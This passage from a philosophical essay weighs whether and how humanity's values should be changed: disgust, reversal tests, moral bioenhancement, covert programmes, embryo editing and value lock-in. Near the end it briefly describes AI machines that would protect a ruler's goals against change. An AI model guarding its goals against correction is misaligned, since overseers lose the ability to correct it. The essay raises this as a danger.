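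Anger can be mistaken too, but other people can check the reasons for it. The same check works quite well on proposed changes of value. A mother horrified by a pill that would make her indifferent to her child's murder can say what is wrong with it, and her explanation would move someone who felt no horror. Opponents of interracial marriage could not point to a victim. The case of the infants in Yudkowsky's story falls in between, because people who object to eating them can say what they value, but that may not move anyone who doesn't already share the value.

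### An alarm built for poisons

The philosopher Daniel Kelly goes further than Nussbaum. According to the publisher's summary on 49th Shelf, his book *Yuck!* (2011) traces disgust to a cognitive system that evolved to protect people from poisons and parasites and is poorly suited to moral questions. Besong rejects Kelly's conclusion, which *Being Appropriately Disgusted* calls the "irrelevancy thesis": people should give feelings of disgust no weight when they judge whether an action is right.

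An evolutionary origin is not enough to discredit a feeling. Parents' love for their children also evolved, presumably for reasons unrelated to morality. The psychologist Joshua Greene asked where correcting the short-sightedness of human moral nature ends and obliterating it begins, and Kelly takes up this problem in *Selective Debunking Arguments, Folk Psychology, and Empirical Moral Psychology*. Kelly's argument against disgust does not apply to everything that evolved. An animal may die from eating bad meat but misses only one meal by refusing good meat, so a system for avoiding poison should produce many false alarms. It will probably also produce them when it responds to people and practices.

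This is a good reason not to let disgust settle the question, but it doesn't follow that we should ignore it. People put up with over-sensitive smoke detectors because a fire is much worse than a false alarm. Similarly, if a species is considering a change it could not undo, disgust can be worth heeding as a reason to stop and investigate, even if it is often wrong, provided people are willing to go ahead if they find no problem.

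### Does disgust make moral judgements harsher?

Some psychologists have made a more radical claim, that disgust directly causes people to condemn things. To test this, experimenters disgust people with something irrelevant and then ask for moral judgements. In one study, people hypnotised to feel a pang of disgust at an ordinary word judged misdeeds more severely when the description contained it. Others made their judgements in a room that smelled of a novelty "fart spray". If such effects were large, people would have reason to worry that their horror at a new idea came from something unrelated to it, such as a bad smell.

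*Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (Landy and Goodwin, 2015) combined fifty studies, nineteen of them unpublished, of whether disgust from an unrelated source makes moral judgements harsher. The overall effect was *d* = 0.11, which means that the disgusted group's average judgement was harsher by 0.11 standard deviations, a measure of how much individuals vary. In a random pair with one person from each group, the disgusted person would be the harsher judge about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if disgust made no difference. Landy and Goodwin calculate that disgust explains 0.3 per cent of the variation in people's judgements.

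Even that estimate is probably too high. The published studies had an average effect of 0.17 and the unpublished ones 0.03, which suggests that journals preferred positive results. Small studies should scatter evenly on both sides of the true effect, but too few of the published ones fell on the low side. When Landy and Goodwin used a standard method to fill in ten apparently missing studies, the effect fell to −0.01. The method involves some guesswork, but its result is close to the average for the unpublished studies they found.

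They also point out that many of the experiments gave people something to disapprove of. A popular method was to show a film scene in which a drug addict searches a filthy public toilet for his drugs, and viewers may have disapproved of the addict. In another study, people sat at a greasy desk and may have been annoyed with the experimenters. Landy and Goodwin therefore regard 0.11 as an upper limit.

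The effect was larger when the disgust came through taste or smell, but the most striking of those results has not held up. In 2011 Kendall Eskine and colleagues reported that people who drank something bitter judged misdeeds much more harshly than people who drank water or something sweet. *From the GRIM archive* (2025), a blog post that reanalyses their data, found that the experimenters had also recorded how appalling people found each misdeed. The drinks made no statistically significant difference to this measure, and the 2011 article never mentioned it. Several laboratories have also repeated the experiment, with more than a thousand people in all, and *Reexamining the Effect of Gustatory Disgust on Moral Judgment* reports little or no support for the original finding.

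Disgust also does not seem to be specially linked to harsh moral judgement. People who are easily disgusted tend to judge wrongdoing harshly, but *Re-evaluating moral disgust* (2019) found that people sensitive to many other feelings also make more extreme judgements, about moral and non-moral matters alike.

These results help Kass a little, because they make it less likely that bad smells strongly influence moral judgement, but they do not confirm that repugnance is wise. The experiments used disgust unrelated to the question being judged, while someone repelled by a proposed change is repelled by the change itself, and her feeling may well result from her judgement. Landy and Goodwin describe an experiment in which people considered whether someone should commit incest to prevent serious harm. Their beliefs about what would cause the least harm predicted their answers better than their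 disgust did. Researchers also still disagree about whether wrongdoing causes physical disgust or whether people merely use the word to express disapproval, according to *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (2025).

A feeling that results from a judgement adds no evidence for it. If a woman decides that a change would be cruel and feels sick as a result, she has one reason to refuse it, the cruelty, and her sickness is not a second one.

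### The reversal tests

Even a calm, considered judgement against a change may come from status quo bias, an unjustified preference for the way things are. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) cites a study of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. Researchers offered everyone the same six combinations of price and reliability. In the group with the reliable supply, 60.2 per cent preferred what they already had, and 5.7 per cent wanted the cheaper, less reliable service. In the other group, 58.3 per cent preferred their own unreliable service, and 5.8 per cent chose the reliable one.

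Bostrom and Ord designed two tests to detect status quo bias in ethics. Their main example is a safe treatment that would make people more intelligent. Suppose someone thinks the results would be bad overall. Under the *reversal test*, she has to consider whether making people slightly less intelligent would be good. Almost nobody thinks so. If she doesn't either, she must believe that human intelligence is at a level where any small change, up or down, would make things worse. Few of the possible levels can have that property, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the present one did. If she cannot explain why it does, she has reason to suspect that she is biased.

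Someone who opposes changing a trait may be able to explain why it should stay as it is. Bostrom and Ord accept that evolution has probably given people hearts of about the right size, though they doubt that it has done the same for intelligence, because conditions have changed so much since the Stone Age. They also accept that the cost of change can justify leaving things alone. If everyone became four inches taller, people would have to replace their clothes and rebuild their doorways for no obvious benefit.

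Their *double reversal test* is meant to deal with such explanations all at once. It has several steps:

1. A poison gets into the water supply and will cause mild brain damage. Nobody can remove it, but a permanent treatment would raise intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage. It seems clear that people should take the treatment.
2. Years later, the poison is about to disappear. Because the treatment is permanent, people will become more intelligent than they were before the accident.
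3. They could prevent this by putting more poison in the water. That seems absurd.
4. But if they do nothing, they will end up where they would have been if they had simply taken the treatment without any accident. If that outcome is good, there is a strong case for taking the treatment now.

The argument is persuasive because anyone who worries about risk or disruption should have the same worries at the third step, and hardly anyone thinks those worries would justify poisoning the water. Bostrom and Ord limit their conclusion to consequences. Someone who thinks it wrong to redesign human beings, whatever the results, could accept a rise in intelligence that happened by itself and still refuse to cause one.

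Kass faced a similar challenge. A friend asked him to imagine that people naturally reproduced without sex and that an inventor proposed introducing it. Would Kass then defend asexual reproduction because it was natural? He replied that beings without sexual reproduction could never have become human, because the search for a mate makes animals look beyond themselves and is the origin of love and sociability. Whether or not that is true, it is the right kind of reply, because it gives a reason to prefer sexual reproduction other than that we already have it.

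### Turning the tests on a value

Concern for strangers can also vary by degree, so both tests seem to apply to it. Many people would refuse a drug that made them care half as much about strangers, and many would also refuse one that made them care twice as much, because they would have less left for their own families. Under the reversal test, anyone who refuses both has to explain why their present level of concern is best.

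They have an explanation that was not available for intelligence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a parent has 100 coins to divide between her own child and a stranger's, and that each further coin helps a child less than the one before. She values a division at

√(coins for her child) + *s* × √(coins for the stranger's child),

where *s* is the strength of her concern for strangers. If *s* is 1/2, she does best by giving 20 coins away. If a drug lowered *s* to 1/3, she would give 10, and if it raised *s* to 1, she would give 50. The table shows how people with each level of concern would score the three gifts.

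| Strength of concern (*s*) | 10 coins given | 20 coins given | 50 coins given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | **10.54** | 10.43 | 9.43 |
| 1/2 | 11.07 | **11.18** | 10.61 |
| 1 | 12.65 | 13.42 | **14.14** |

When people judge changes to a value by that same value, they will think a move in either direction makes things worse, whatever level they start from. Bostrom and Ord's test relies on the present level being unlikely to be the best one, but here the present level will always seem best because it sets the standard people judge by. A parent who refuses both drugs may therefore be consistent and free of bias. But a Babyeater could defend his own values in the same way, so passing the test does not show that a value is good.

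The double reversal test has the same problem. Suppose the poison weakens concern for strangers and a permanent treatment restores it. People would have to take the treatment before the poison took effect, since afterwards they might not miss what they had lost. Years later the poison is about to disappear, and everyone's concern will rise from 1/2 to 1. If people decide beforehand whether to prevent the rise, they will judge by the lower level and may see a reason to prevent it, whereas if they decide afterwards, they will be glad of it. Timing should matter much less for intelligence, because people want cures for diseases both before and after they become cleverer.

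Most people would probably still refuse to poison the water. But they might refuse because poisoning people is wrong, or because they already suspect that they care too little about strangers. In either case, status quo bias isn't needed to explain why they turned down the drug earlier.

Bostrom and Ord also consider repeating the whole sequence. They ask whether there is a point at which someone should stop a series of poisonings and treatments that would leave people far more intelligent than they are today. There may be no such point for intelligence. But a similar series of changes to people's concern for others might end with parents who felt no more for their own children than for anyone else's, and the people who began it would have good reason to object to that. As in Alexander's story about Gandhi, each step would be acceptable to whoever took it.

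The tests do work on a value when people can judge it by their *other* values. A man who gives little to charity may wish he were more generous. If so, he already has a reason to change and may be resisting only out of habit. Changing everyone at once can also help people by the standards they hold now. Suppose one child in ten is an orphan, and parents care only about their own children, who may become orphans too. If nobody gives anything to strangers, nine children in ten have 100 coins and the tenth has none. On the square-root scale, a parent's own child can expect 0.9 × 10 = 9. If everyone cared enough to give 10 coins, every child would have 90, and the same parent's child could expect √90, or about 9.49. So even parents who don't care about strangers would have a reason to want everyone to start caring, although a tax might achieve the same result.

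Bostrom and Ord say that the reversal test gives a less definite answer when the proposed change is very large, because it is less surprising if the best level lies somewhere within a wide range. Vaccari argues in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?* that people can call a future state better only if they can see it as continuing values they already hold, because they cannot agree to values that strike them as alien. If the life of a transformed humanity is as hard to imagine as Vaccari thinks, that is a difficulty for anyone who promises it would be better, and equally for anyone who says it would be worse in every respect.

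### Keeping what already exists

Some philosophers think a preference for what exists can be justified even when it has no further explanation. The socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen defended this kind of conservatism in *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011). He held that people have a reason to keep a valuable thing because it is that particular thing, even if they could replace it with something somewhat better. Suppose a town could demolish its old church and build a slightly finer one on the site. Someone who cared only about the total amount of beauty would approve. Cohen thought such a person treated the church as a mere container for value and failed to value the church itself.

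Cohen also recognised personal value, which a thing has because of someone's history with it. An old watch, for example, may matter to its owner even when better ones are easy to find. Both kinds of value give a reason to keep a thing, but a large enough improvement can outweigh that reason. Nor does the reason extend to bad things such as injustice, which Cohen did not want to conserve.

In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (2015), Jacob Nebel connects this view to the psychological research. He argues that favouring the status quo is sometimes fully rational, although many economists and philosophers assume it is always irrational. If rationality only requires consistent preferences, people can meet that requirement while preferring what they already have. If it requires them to respond to what is really valuable, Cohen may be right that existing things of value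 call for a special response.

If so, the reversal test can reveal a preference for the present state without showing that the preference is a mistake. A conservative of this kind would accept that if people had evolved with somewhat different loves and friendships, they would have had the same reason to keep those. She doesn't have to believe that human life is the best possible, so she doesn't have to explain why we happen to have the best one. This fits how some readers felt when they wanted to refuse the Superhappies' offer but could not say that the Superhappies' life was worse than their own.

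Cohen's view has limits when applied to changing values. The church has value whether or not anyone in the town is fond of it, but people must decide that a human attachment such as grief is valuable before they can apply his reasoning to it, and that is often what they are arguing about. The reason the view gives is also fairly weak by design, so it might justify turning down a modest improvement but hardly one that ended a great evil. If the reason were stronger, it would support making present values permanent, which is itself dangerous.

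Nicholas Agar gives a different defence in *Humanity's End* (2010). He claims that members of one species may properly value experiences and ways of living that have no value for members of another. People might then have good reason to refuse an enhancement that would turn them into a different kind of being, even if the resulting beings had excellent lives by their own standards and never regretted the change. Agar objects to radical enhancement and is much more favourable to moderate improvements. On this view it is a mistake to look for a neutral standard that rates both lives, so people don't have to justify the human one by such a standard.

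It is less clear why a species should be the relevant unit. A monk and a racing driver are both human but value very different lives, and a person might have more in common with a sociable, curious alien than with either. Agar's claim is most convincing for values that depend on features nearly all humans share, such as a long childhood and the need for particular other people. The Babyeaters could use this claim, like the argument for refusal, just as well as humans could.

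### What people refuse to change

In *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals* (2008), Jason Riis, Joseph Simmons and Geoffrey Goodwin reported four studies of whether young, healthy people would take drugs to improve various abilities. Participants were much more reluctant to improve traits they considered fundamental to who they are. Many would take a drug to improve their memory or reflexes, but few would take one to become kinder. Their view of a drug's moral acceptability was a better predictor of whether they wanted it to be legal than of whether they would take it themselves, so their reluctance was not simply moral disapproval.

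The reluctance also depended on wording. More people were interested in changing a fundamental trait when an advertisement presented the drug as *enabling* them to be who they were than when it presented the drug as enhancing them. The drug was the same, but the two descriptions suggest different things about what it does, so the shift doesn't prove bias. A shy man may want a drug that lets out the friendliness he already has, but not one that replaces his personality with a friendlier one.

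Kindness seems to matter so much because people regard moral character as the core of a person. In *The Essential Moral Self* (2014), Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols described people who had lost abilities or traits, for example through a brain injury or a pill, and asked how far each was still the same person. Across five experiments, moral traits mattered more to the answers than memory, perception or ordinary personality. Strohminger and Nichols later surveyed 248 relatives of patients with neurodegenerative diseases and found that changes in moral character did most to make relatives feel that the patient was no longer the person they had known. Parfit's young nobleman took a similar view of himself when he asked his wife to think of him as dead if he lost his ideals.

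The direction of the change also seems to matter. Kevin Tobia (2015) found that people who read about a man whose character changed after an accident were more inclined to say he was not the same person if he had become cruel than if he had become kind. This suggests that judgements of identity partly express approval or disapproval, so people who say a change would destroy who they are may be repeating that they think it bad. Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom (2018) raised another doubt. Someone who calls her brother "a different person" usually means that he has changed a great deal, and still expects him to repay the money he owes her.

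Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), is the most famous case of people refusing an attractive change. The machine would give its user any experiences he liked while his body floated in a tank, and he would believe that everything was real. Nozick expected people to refuse, and concluded that they care about more than how their lives feel from the inside. In a later survey by Dan Weijers, more than four in five students refused.

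In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), Felipe De Brigard reversed Nozick's thought experiment by asking small groups of students to imagine learning that they were already in an experience machine and could leave it for their real lives. Nearly nine in ten chose to stay when told that they were really prisoners in a high-security jail. About half stayed when told nothing about their real lives, or when told that they were rich artists in Monaco. If people cared about reality as much as their refusal of Nozick's offer suggests, many more should have wanted to leave. De Brigard's explanation is that people prefer the life they are used to, whether or not it is real.

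Cohen's followers could accept the finding but reject the word "bias". The students imagined losing their friends and everything they had worked for, and they may have thought these worth keeping even in a machine. Weijers tried to remove this attachment by having people choose for a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his time in a machine, and their answers were fairly evenly divided. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) found that people were much more willing to take a pill that gave them pleasant experiences than to enter Nozick's machine. Part of the refusal therefore seems to be a reaction to the tank and the wires, and Kelly would tell people to ignore that kind of reaction.

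De Brigard's method is less useful for a change of values. Suppose someone learns that she cares about strangers only because of a drug she took years ago, and that she can become indifferent again. She would probably refuse, but this would not show status quo bias, since she would have the same reason as Gandhi has for refusing the murder pill.

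## Who may decide for a whole species?

A change to a whole species' values will nearly always affect people who did not agree to it, including people who are not yet born. If a woman learns that she cares about strangers only because her government put a drug in everyone's food, she can ask what entitled it to do so, even if she is glad to be kinder. If she had taken the drug herself, she alone would be responsible for the change.

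### The argument from catastrophe

In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), the philosophers Persson and Savulescu make the best-known case for changing everyone. For most of history, people lived in groups small enough for everyone to know each other, and their tools affected only their immediate surroundings. Persson and Savulescu think human morality is still adapted to those conditions. But a few states have been able to destroy the world since the middle of the twentieth century, and perhaps millions of people will gain that power this century. They doubt that moral education can remove the danger, so they call for moral bioenhancement to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice.

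Much of Persson and Savulescu's argument depends on the claim that it is easier to do harm than good. Most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but few ever get the chance to save as many. Removing any one of the many things a life depends on will end it, whereas a rescuer secures only one of them. Harris (2010) replied in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* that Schuringa probably saved everyone on a plane carrying 290 people. Persson and Savulescu answer, it seems rightly, that such opportunities are rare and that nobody can create them at will. In the extreme case, which they call Ultimate Harm, someone makes worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever. Nobody could do an equal amount of good, because nobody can guarantee that life will continue.

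Harris quotes an earlier paper in which they wrote that "safe, effective moral enhancement would be compulsory." To see why they might want this, suppose, using invented numbers, that one person in 100 million would destroy the world if he could. In a population of eight billion, that is 80 people. If each has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding in any year, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 55 per cent. If a voluntary programme reached nine people in ten at random, eight of the 80 would remain dangerous and the risk would fall to about 8 per cent. But dangerous people may be especially likely to refuse. If half of the 80 refused, the risk would still be 33 per cent.

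The same numbers are a problem for a compulsory programme, which would have to find people determined to hide, in every country. It would also need officials to run it. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog post *Moral enhancement won't work for the very reason it is claimed to be desirable* (2014) points out that if people are as morally deficient as Persson and Savulescu suppose, the officials will be too. The problem remains even if only a few people are wicked and the rest run the programme, because Persson and Savulescu also think that ordinary people are poorly equipped to care about distant strangers, and the officials would be ordinary people deciding for billions of them.

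### The freedom to do wrong

Harris takes his main objection from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says that he made man "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall." Harris argues that being good is a choice only for someone who could have done otherwise. He also doubts that a drug could weaken bad aversions without weakening good ones, such as the aversion people feel towards someone who has tortured a person they love. And he thinks that much prejudice rests on false beliefs. Correcting a false belief would not require anyone to change their values. Harris credits education, law and public disapproval with a dramatic reduction in racism over the past century.

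Persson and Savulescu answer the point about freedom with a dilemma. If earlier causes fully determine what people choose and people are still free, then someone whom a drug has made reliably good is as free as someone who was reliably good already. If freedom requires choices that no cause fully determines, a drug cannot fully determine them either, and people will still be able to do wrong. In both cases, enhanced people would act for the same reasons as the most moral people do today, and few would call a kind person unfree because she finds it unthinkable to kill her neighbour.

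This is a good answer to the idea that a reliably good character takes away freedom, but it is less helpful in explaining what gives one person the right to shape another's character. In *Better living through chemistry*, Sparrow objects that whoever enhances people will wield power over them. He relies on Philip Pettit's account of freedom, on which a slave with a kind master is unfree because the master could interfere at any time, even if he never does. Sparrow admits that moral enhancement might be justified in theory, but he expects people to use any such technology to do harm much more often than good.

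The two sides have also argued about the God Machine, an imaginary computer that predicts people's decisions and prevents them from deciding to commit atrocities. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, hold that people would keep extensive freedom and that preventing harm to victims justifies the loss of the rest. Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, asks whether anything that denied people the chance to choose to be good could count as moral enhancement. William Simkulet, quoted in *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, suggests calling such cases "moral compulsion". That seems the better name, since a murderer connected to the machine would keep the same values but be unable to act on them.

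Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, points out that Harris still has to explain why the freedom to fall is worth more than good behaviour. This is very hard for mass murder, because the victims would die so that the murderer could keep that freedom. It is easier for small lies and unkindness. The argument from catastrophe is therefore strongest for a narrow change that removes only the desire to kill on a huge scale, since most people would lose nothing they value. The argument is weaker for a general increase in altruism, because decent people disagree about how much they owe to strangers and how much to their own children.

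### Keeping the programme secret

Parker Crutchfield, a bioethicist at Western Michigan University, thinks a compulsory programme should also be secret. His book *Moral Enhancement and the Public Good* (2021) argues that everyone should receive a substance that makes people morally better and, according to a summary on the philosophers' directory PhilPeople, that they should receive it without their knowledge. In an earlier article he treated compulsory enhancement as a public health measure and argued that a covert programme would serve liberty, equality and even autonomy better than an open one. The argument has some force, because an open programme would have to find and punish people who refused, while a secret one could treat everyone alike without interfering in their lives in that way.

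A covert programme to change people's values would interfere with them even if they never learned of it. John Locke imagined a man who wakes in a locked room with a friend he has longed to see. He is happy to stay and doesn't try the door, but he is not free to leave. Citizens under a covert programme would be in a similar position, and they also couldn't vote against it or challenge it in court. Kant held that a policy affecting other people's rights is unjust if it can succeed only when kept secret.

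Secrecy would also undermine both usual safeguards. A man who lost his love of music would not know to report it as a side effect, and his doctor might treat him for depression. Nobody would ask to reverse a change they did not know about. If the secret came out, people might stop trusting vaccines and tap water.

If the drug made people fairer and more considerate, it would probably also make them less willing to deceive billions of others, so officials who took it might reveal the programme. If they exempted themselves, the least enhanced people would be in charge of everyone else.

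Crutchfield argues that enhancement should be covert *if* it should be compulsory. A critic who objects to covert enhancement might accept this and conclude that enhancement should not be compulsory. But it is simpler to deny that compulsory enhancement should be covert. An open compulsory programme would be coercive, but people could at least find its mistakes and campaign to end it.

### Ticks and red meat

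Crutchfield and Blake Hereth made a more specific proposal in *Beneficial Bloodsucking* (*Bioethics*, 2025). They argue that if eating meat is wrong, it is also wrong to stop the spread of alpha-gal syndrome, an allergy to mammal meat spread by the lone star tick. Casterline, Franzese and colleagues estimate in *α-Gal Syndrome in the South* that 450,000 Americans have the condition.

Wallace (2025), in *Meat allergy from ticks framed as a moral good in paper*, sets out what they call the Convergence Argument:

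1. An intervention is strongly obligatory, unless something outweighs it, if it makes the world better, violates nobody's rights and promotes virtue.
2. Spreading the allergy would make the world better, because people would eat less meat, which harms animals and the climate.
3. It would violate nobody's rights, because it is comparable to vaccination.
4. It would promote virtue, because people would be less inclined to do something wrong.
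5. Spreading the allergy is therefore strongly obligatory, unless something outweighs it.

Lone star ticks also carry dangerous infections, so Crutchfield and Hereth suggest editing the ticks' genes so that they stop carrying those infections, reliably carry the allergy and can live in new places. They also consider giving people a synthetic version of the allergy by injection. Few people would volunteer, and forcing them would threaten their autonomy. Crutchfield and Hereth think using ticks would avoid this problem.

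Nobody can yet do any of this. Symonds (2026), in *Controversy over WMed professors' paper on spreading tickborne disease leads to Snopes article*, reports that the university's medical school called the article a thought experiment after it caused an outcry online in May 2026. Koeder (2026), in *Published today*, thinks the article's purpose was to draw attention to the cruelty of the meat industry. But its reasoning is still worth answering, because it could be used to support real interventions.

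Ebert and Koeder dispute all three claims about the allergy in a reply published in the same journal. They argue that people who give up red meat mostly eat more poultry and fish. If a steer provides as much meat as 150 chickens, a village that switched from beef to chicken would kill 150 chickens for every steer it spared. The climate might still benefit, since beef causes much higher emissions than chicken, but the animals would be worse off. Ebert (2026) explains in *Why making people allergic to meat isn't the solution* that vaccination is usually voluntary and benefits the patient, while the ticks would give people a potentially lifelong illness against their will.

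Catholic World Report notes that Crutchfield and Hereth defend the bites as "infringements" of the right against bodily interference, not "violations". In moral philosophy, to infringe a right is to act against it, and to violate it is to do so without adequate justification. But their justification depends on the premise that eating meat is wrong, which most people reject. A sect that believed alcohol was sinful could use the same reasoning to release an insect whose bite made people allergic to wine. The allergy may also be more dangerous than they assume, since their abstract describes it as severe but nonfatal, while the public health report describes it as life-threatening.

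On virtue, Ebert and Koeder reply that people with the allergy would avoid meat out of fear for themselves, not out of concern for animals. Suppose a woman values a steak at 5 and an allergic reaction at −40, and the tick raises her chance of a reaction from 0 to 0.5. The steak is now worth 5 − 20 = −15 to her, so she refuses it. The tick has changed a probability but not her values, as when the shopper stopped believing in fluoride. She might still order chicken, and if a doctor cured her, she would order steak again, which she would not do if she had come to care about cattle.

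Crutchfield and Hereth claim that the allergy improves people's "capacity for moral behavior", so they may not mind this. But Harris quotes a stricter definition from the philosopher Tom Douglas, under which moral enhancement gives a person better motives. The allergy does not do that directly, but it might over time, because people who no longer eat beef have less reason to defend it and may find it easier to think about how farmers treat cattle. They might equally resent having the allergy forced on them and become less willing to listen.

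### Those who refuse

Many people would object to being made kinder even if they thought kindness was good. In *Don't Tell Me to Change*, Silver (2026) argues that they have a right to refuse, although he does not discuss moral bioenhancement. He starts from Farbod Akhlaghi's claim that people have a right to make transformative choices and discover who they will become. Silver thinks they also have a right to affirm who they have been by *not* making such a choice. One of his examples is Samuel, a strong seventeen-year-old student who could skip his last year of school and go straight to university. Silver thinks Samuel's parents would wrong him by forcing him to go, even if university would make him happier.

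Silver bases the right on self-authorship, the way people make themselves who they are through their own choices over time. He thinks self-authorship is part of what makes values a person's own, as opposed to urges that happen to move her. The right therefore does not depend on how good a person's life is, and people have it even if they have made bad choices or would be better off changed.

But people can lose this right. Silver suggests that criminals may forfeit it, and so may a bully, whose way of living violates the rights of others. He also considers whether people who benefit from harm to the global poor have already forfeited it. Persson and Savulescu could try to extend this to anyone who refuses a drug that might save the world. But an ordinary person who refuses has done nothing except belong to a population that includes 80 dangerous people. Governments do quarantine healthy travellers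 who might carry a disease, but quarantine lasts only a few weeks and doesn't change their values.

Silver accepts that someone may have a duty to give up the right. In *The Terminator*, Sarah Connor learns that her future son will be needed to save humanity. Silver thinks she perhaps ought to have the child, but is less sure that anyone may demand it of her. Similarly, a species in great danger might be entitled to ask its members to change and to criticise those who refused, but not to drug them.

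### If only some people change

If a government respects Silver's right and changes only volunteers, how much this helps depends on the danger. *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* lists threats that people create deliberately, such as biological weapons, and others that come from apathy, such as climate change and antibiotic resistance. If half the population volunteered and became more willing to cut their emissions, emissions would fall by a useful amount. But changing that half might not prevent anyone from releasing a plague, because the people who want to do so might not volunteer.

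The volunteers might also suffer for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people meet in pairs and each can be generous or selfish. Two generous people get 3 each, and two selfish people get 1 each. When a generous person meets a selfish one, the generous one gets 0 and the selfish one gets 5. If a fraction *f* of the population has become unconditionally generous, the generous get 3*f* on average and the selfish get 5*f* + (1 − *f*) = 1 + 4*f*. Everyone is better off if all are generous than if none are, but each person always does better by staying selfish. When half have changed, the generous average 1.5 and the selfish average 3.

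People might refuse to make a change alone that they would accept if everyone made it. That seems to be a reason for compulsion, but there are less drastic solutions. Laws against cheating could reduce the gain from selfishness, or the volunteers could choose a change that made them generous only to people who returned the favour.

People who refuse might have as much to fear if the volunteers changed a great deal. Crutchfield, in *Engendering Moral Post-persons*, argues that people ought to make themselves better to prevent suffering, and discusses beings who would be morally far beyond present humans. Agar has warned that such beings might have a higher moral status than ordinary people, which could make it right to sacrifice ordinary people for the new beings' benefit. Nobody knows whether moral status works like that, but the changed people could treat others badly because they believed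 they mattered more, even if they were wrong.

### Designing the unborn

Silver's right would not protect children who do not exist yet, because they have made no choices to affirm. He accepts that it would not protect anyone who has only just become autonomous either. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas defended a different protection in *The Future of Human Nature* (2001). He feared that a person who learned that someone else had designed her would be unable to see herself as the sole author of her life. Parents and children normally become equals in time, but a child whose genes were designed can never make the same decision about her designer.

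Upbringing also shapes children without their consent, but Habermas thought it differed from genetic modification because parents have to communicate with the child. As a teenager she can answer back and revise what they taught her, which she cannot do with a gene. He accepted genetic modification to prevent severe disease, because one can reasonably assume that the child would agree.

Habermas overstates the contrast between upbringing and genetic engineering. A child cannot argue with the language she first hears, and some early training lasts for life. Genes rarely determine what a person values, so a woman engineered to tend toward gentleness could still decide to become a boxer. It is also not obvious why a trait that someone chose for her should restrict her more than the same trait acquired by chance. Once parents can choose, leaving a trait to chance is also a decision, and a child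 with a violent temper might ask why they made it.

His objection is more persuasive for values than for height or eyesight. A tall woman can judge whether her parents were right to make her tall, but a woman with engineered loyalty to her parents would use that loyalty to judge what they did. A compulsory programme would make this worse, because a generation that had all received the same alteration would have nobody to compare themselves with, whereas children today can compare their upbringing with that of friends from other families.

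Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* describes another difficulty, the non-identity problem. Each person grew from a particular egg and sperm, so if her parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child, as Harman's fourteen-year-old would if she waited. Large social changes alter whom people marry and when they have children. A programme to change a species' values would do the same, and after a few generations there might be nobody alive who would have existed without it. If their lives are worth living, none of them can say the programme made them worse off.

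In the short run, it matters whether doctors edit embryos or select among them. If they edit an embryo, the resulting child is arguably the same one who would have been born anyway, and she can object to what they did to her. If they make ten embryos and implant the one with the gentlest predicted temperament, the resulting child would not have existed under any other policy. Yet the two children might be equally gentle and have had equally little choice, so it would be strange if only one of them had grounds for concern.

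Parfit concluded that an outcome can be worse even if it is worse for nobody in particular. If the same number of people would live either way, he compared how well off they would be in each case. This comparison works for a policy that leaves descendants poor or ill, but it is harder to apply to values, because the two possible populations might disagree about what a good life is. The reformers cannot solve this problem by saying that their descendants will be grateful. Those descendants would have no other life to compare with, so the programme would not have made them better off either.

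### The rules on heritable editing

The existing rules on heritable genome editing deal mostly with disease and safety. The Oviedo Convention of 1997, a Council of Europe treaty, allows changes to the human genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat illness, and only if the aim is not to alter descendants' genes. In 2020 Françoise Baylis and colleagues found 75 countries that prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy. Five of these allowed some exceptions, and no country they examined expressly permitted the practice. In the United States, Congress has instead used budget laws to bar the federal drug regulator from considering applications for such trials.

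These rules have not always worked. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose CCR5 gene he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A court sent him to prison for three years, and China later made it a crime to implant edited embryos. In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy and other bodies in the field called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing, mainly because nobody could yet do it safely. Later that year two American start-ups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, were publicly promoting research into editing embryos to prevent inherited disease.

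A moratorium gives researchers time to study the risks and the public time to debate. But ten years of safety research would not show whether parents should be allowed to choose a child's values. An exception for disease could also permit some value changes if doctors classified a lack of empathy as a disorder and offered to prevent it. No institution is entitled to decide for the whole species, and each country makes its own law, so one permissive country could serve parents from everywhere else.

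### Haste and permanence

Permanently forbidding all deliberate changes to a species' values would prevent hasty changes, but it would also be dangerous because it could preserve moral mistakes. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill describes *value lock-in*, an event after which a single set of values, or a few, persists for an extremely long time. If the ancient Romans had locked in their values, people might still hold slaves and watch gladiators. MacAskill thinks today's values probably contain comparable mistakes.

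In the past, even very durable values had to survive rebellion, foreign conquest and the death of the rulers who enforced them. MacAskill's main concern is that advanced artificial intelligence could remove these threats. A ruler could give his goals to machines that do not age and can copy themselves exactly. These machines would have the same reason to protect those goals as the realistic agents described by Everitt and colleagues.

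A single change can carry the dangers of both haste and permanence. A compulsory drug that made people content with their new values, for example, could be both a hasty change and a lock-in. Preventing lock-in also requires some permanence, as MacAskill recognises, because a society has to protect the institutions that keep it open, such as free speech.

MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have proposed that humanity should first make itself safe from catastrophe and then spend a long time, perhaps centuries, working out what is worth aiming for, which they call the long reflection. Safety has to come first because the risks of waiting add up. If the chance of extinction is 0.1 per cent a year, a ten-year moratorium carries a risk of about 1 per cent, but a thousand years of reflection carries a risk of 63 per cent. Persson and Savulescu would say that people are not good enough to make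 themselves safe without moral bioenhancement. If so, the species would have to change its values before it could think about whether it should.

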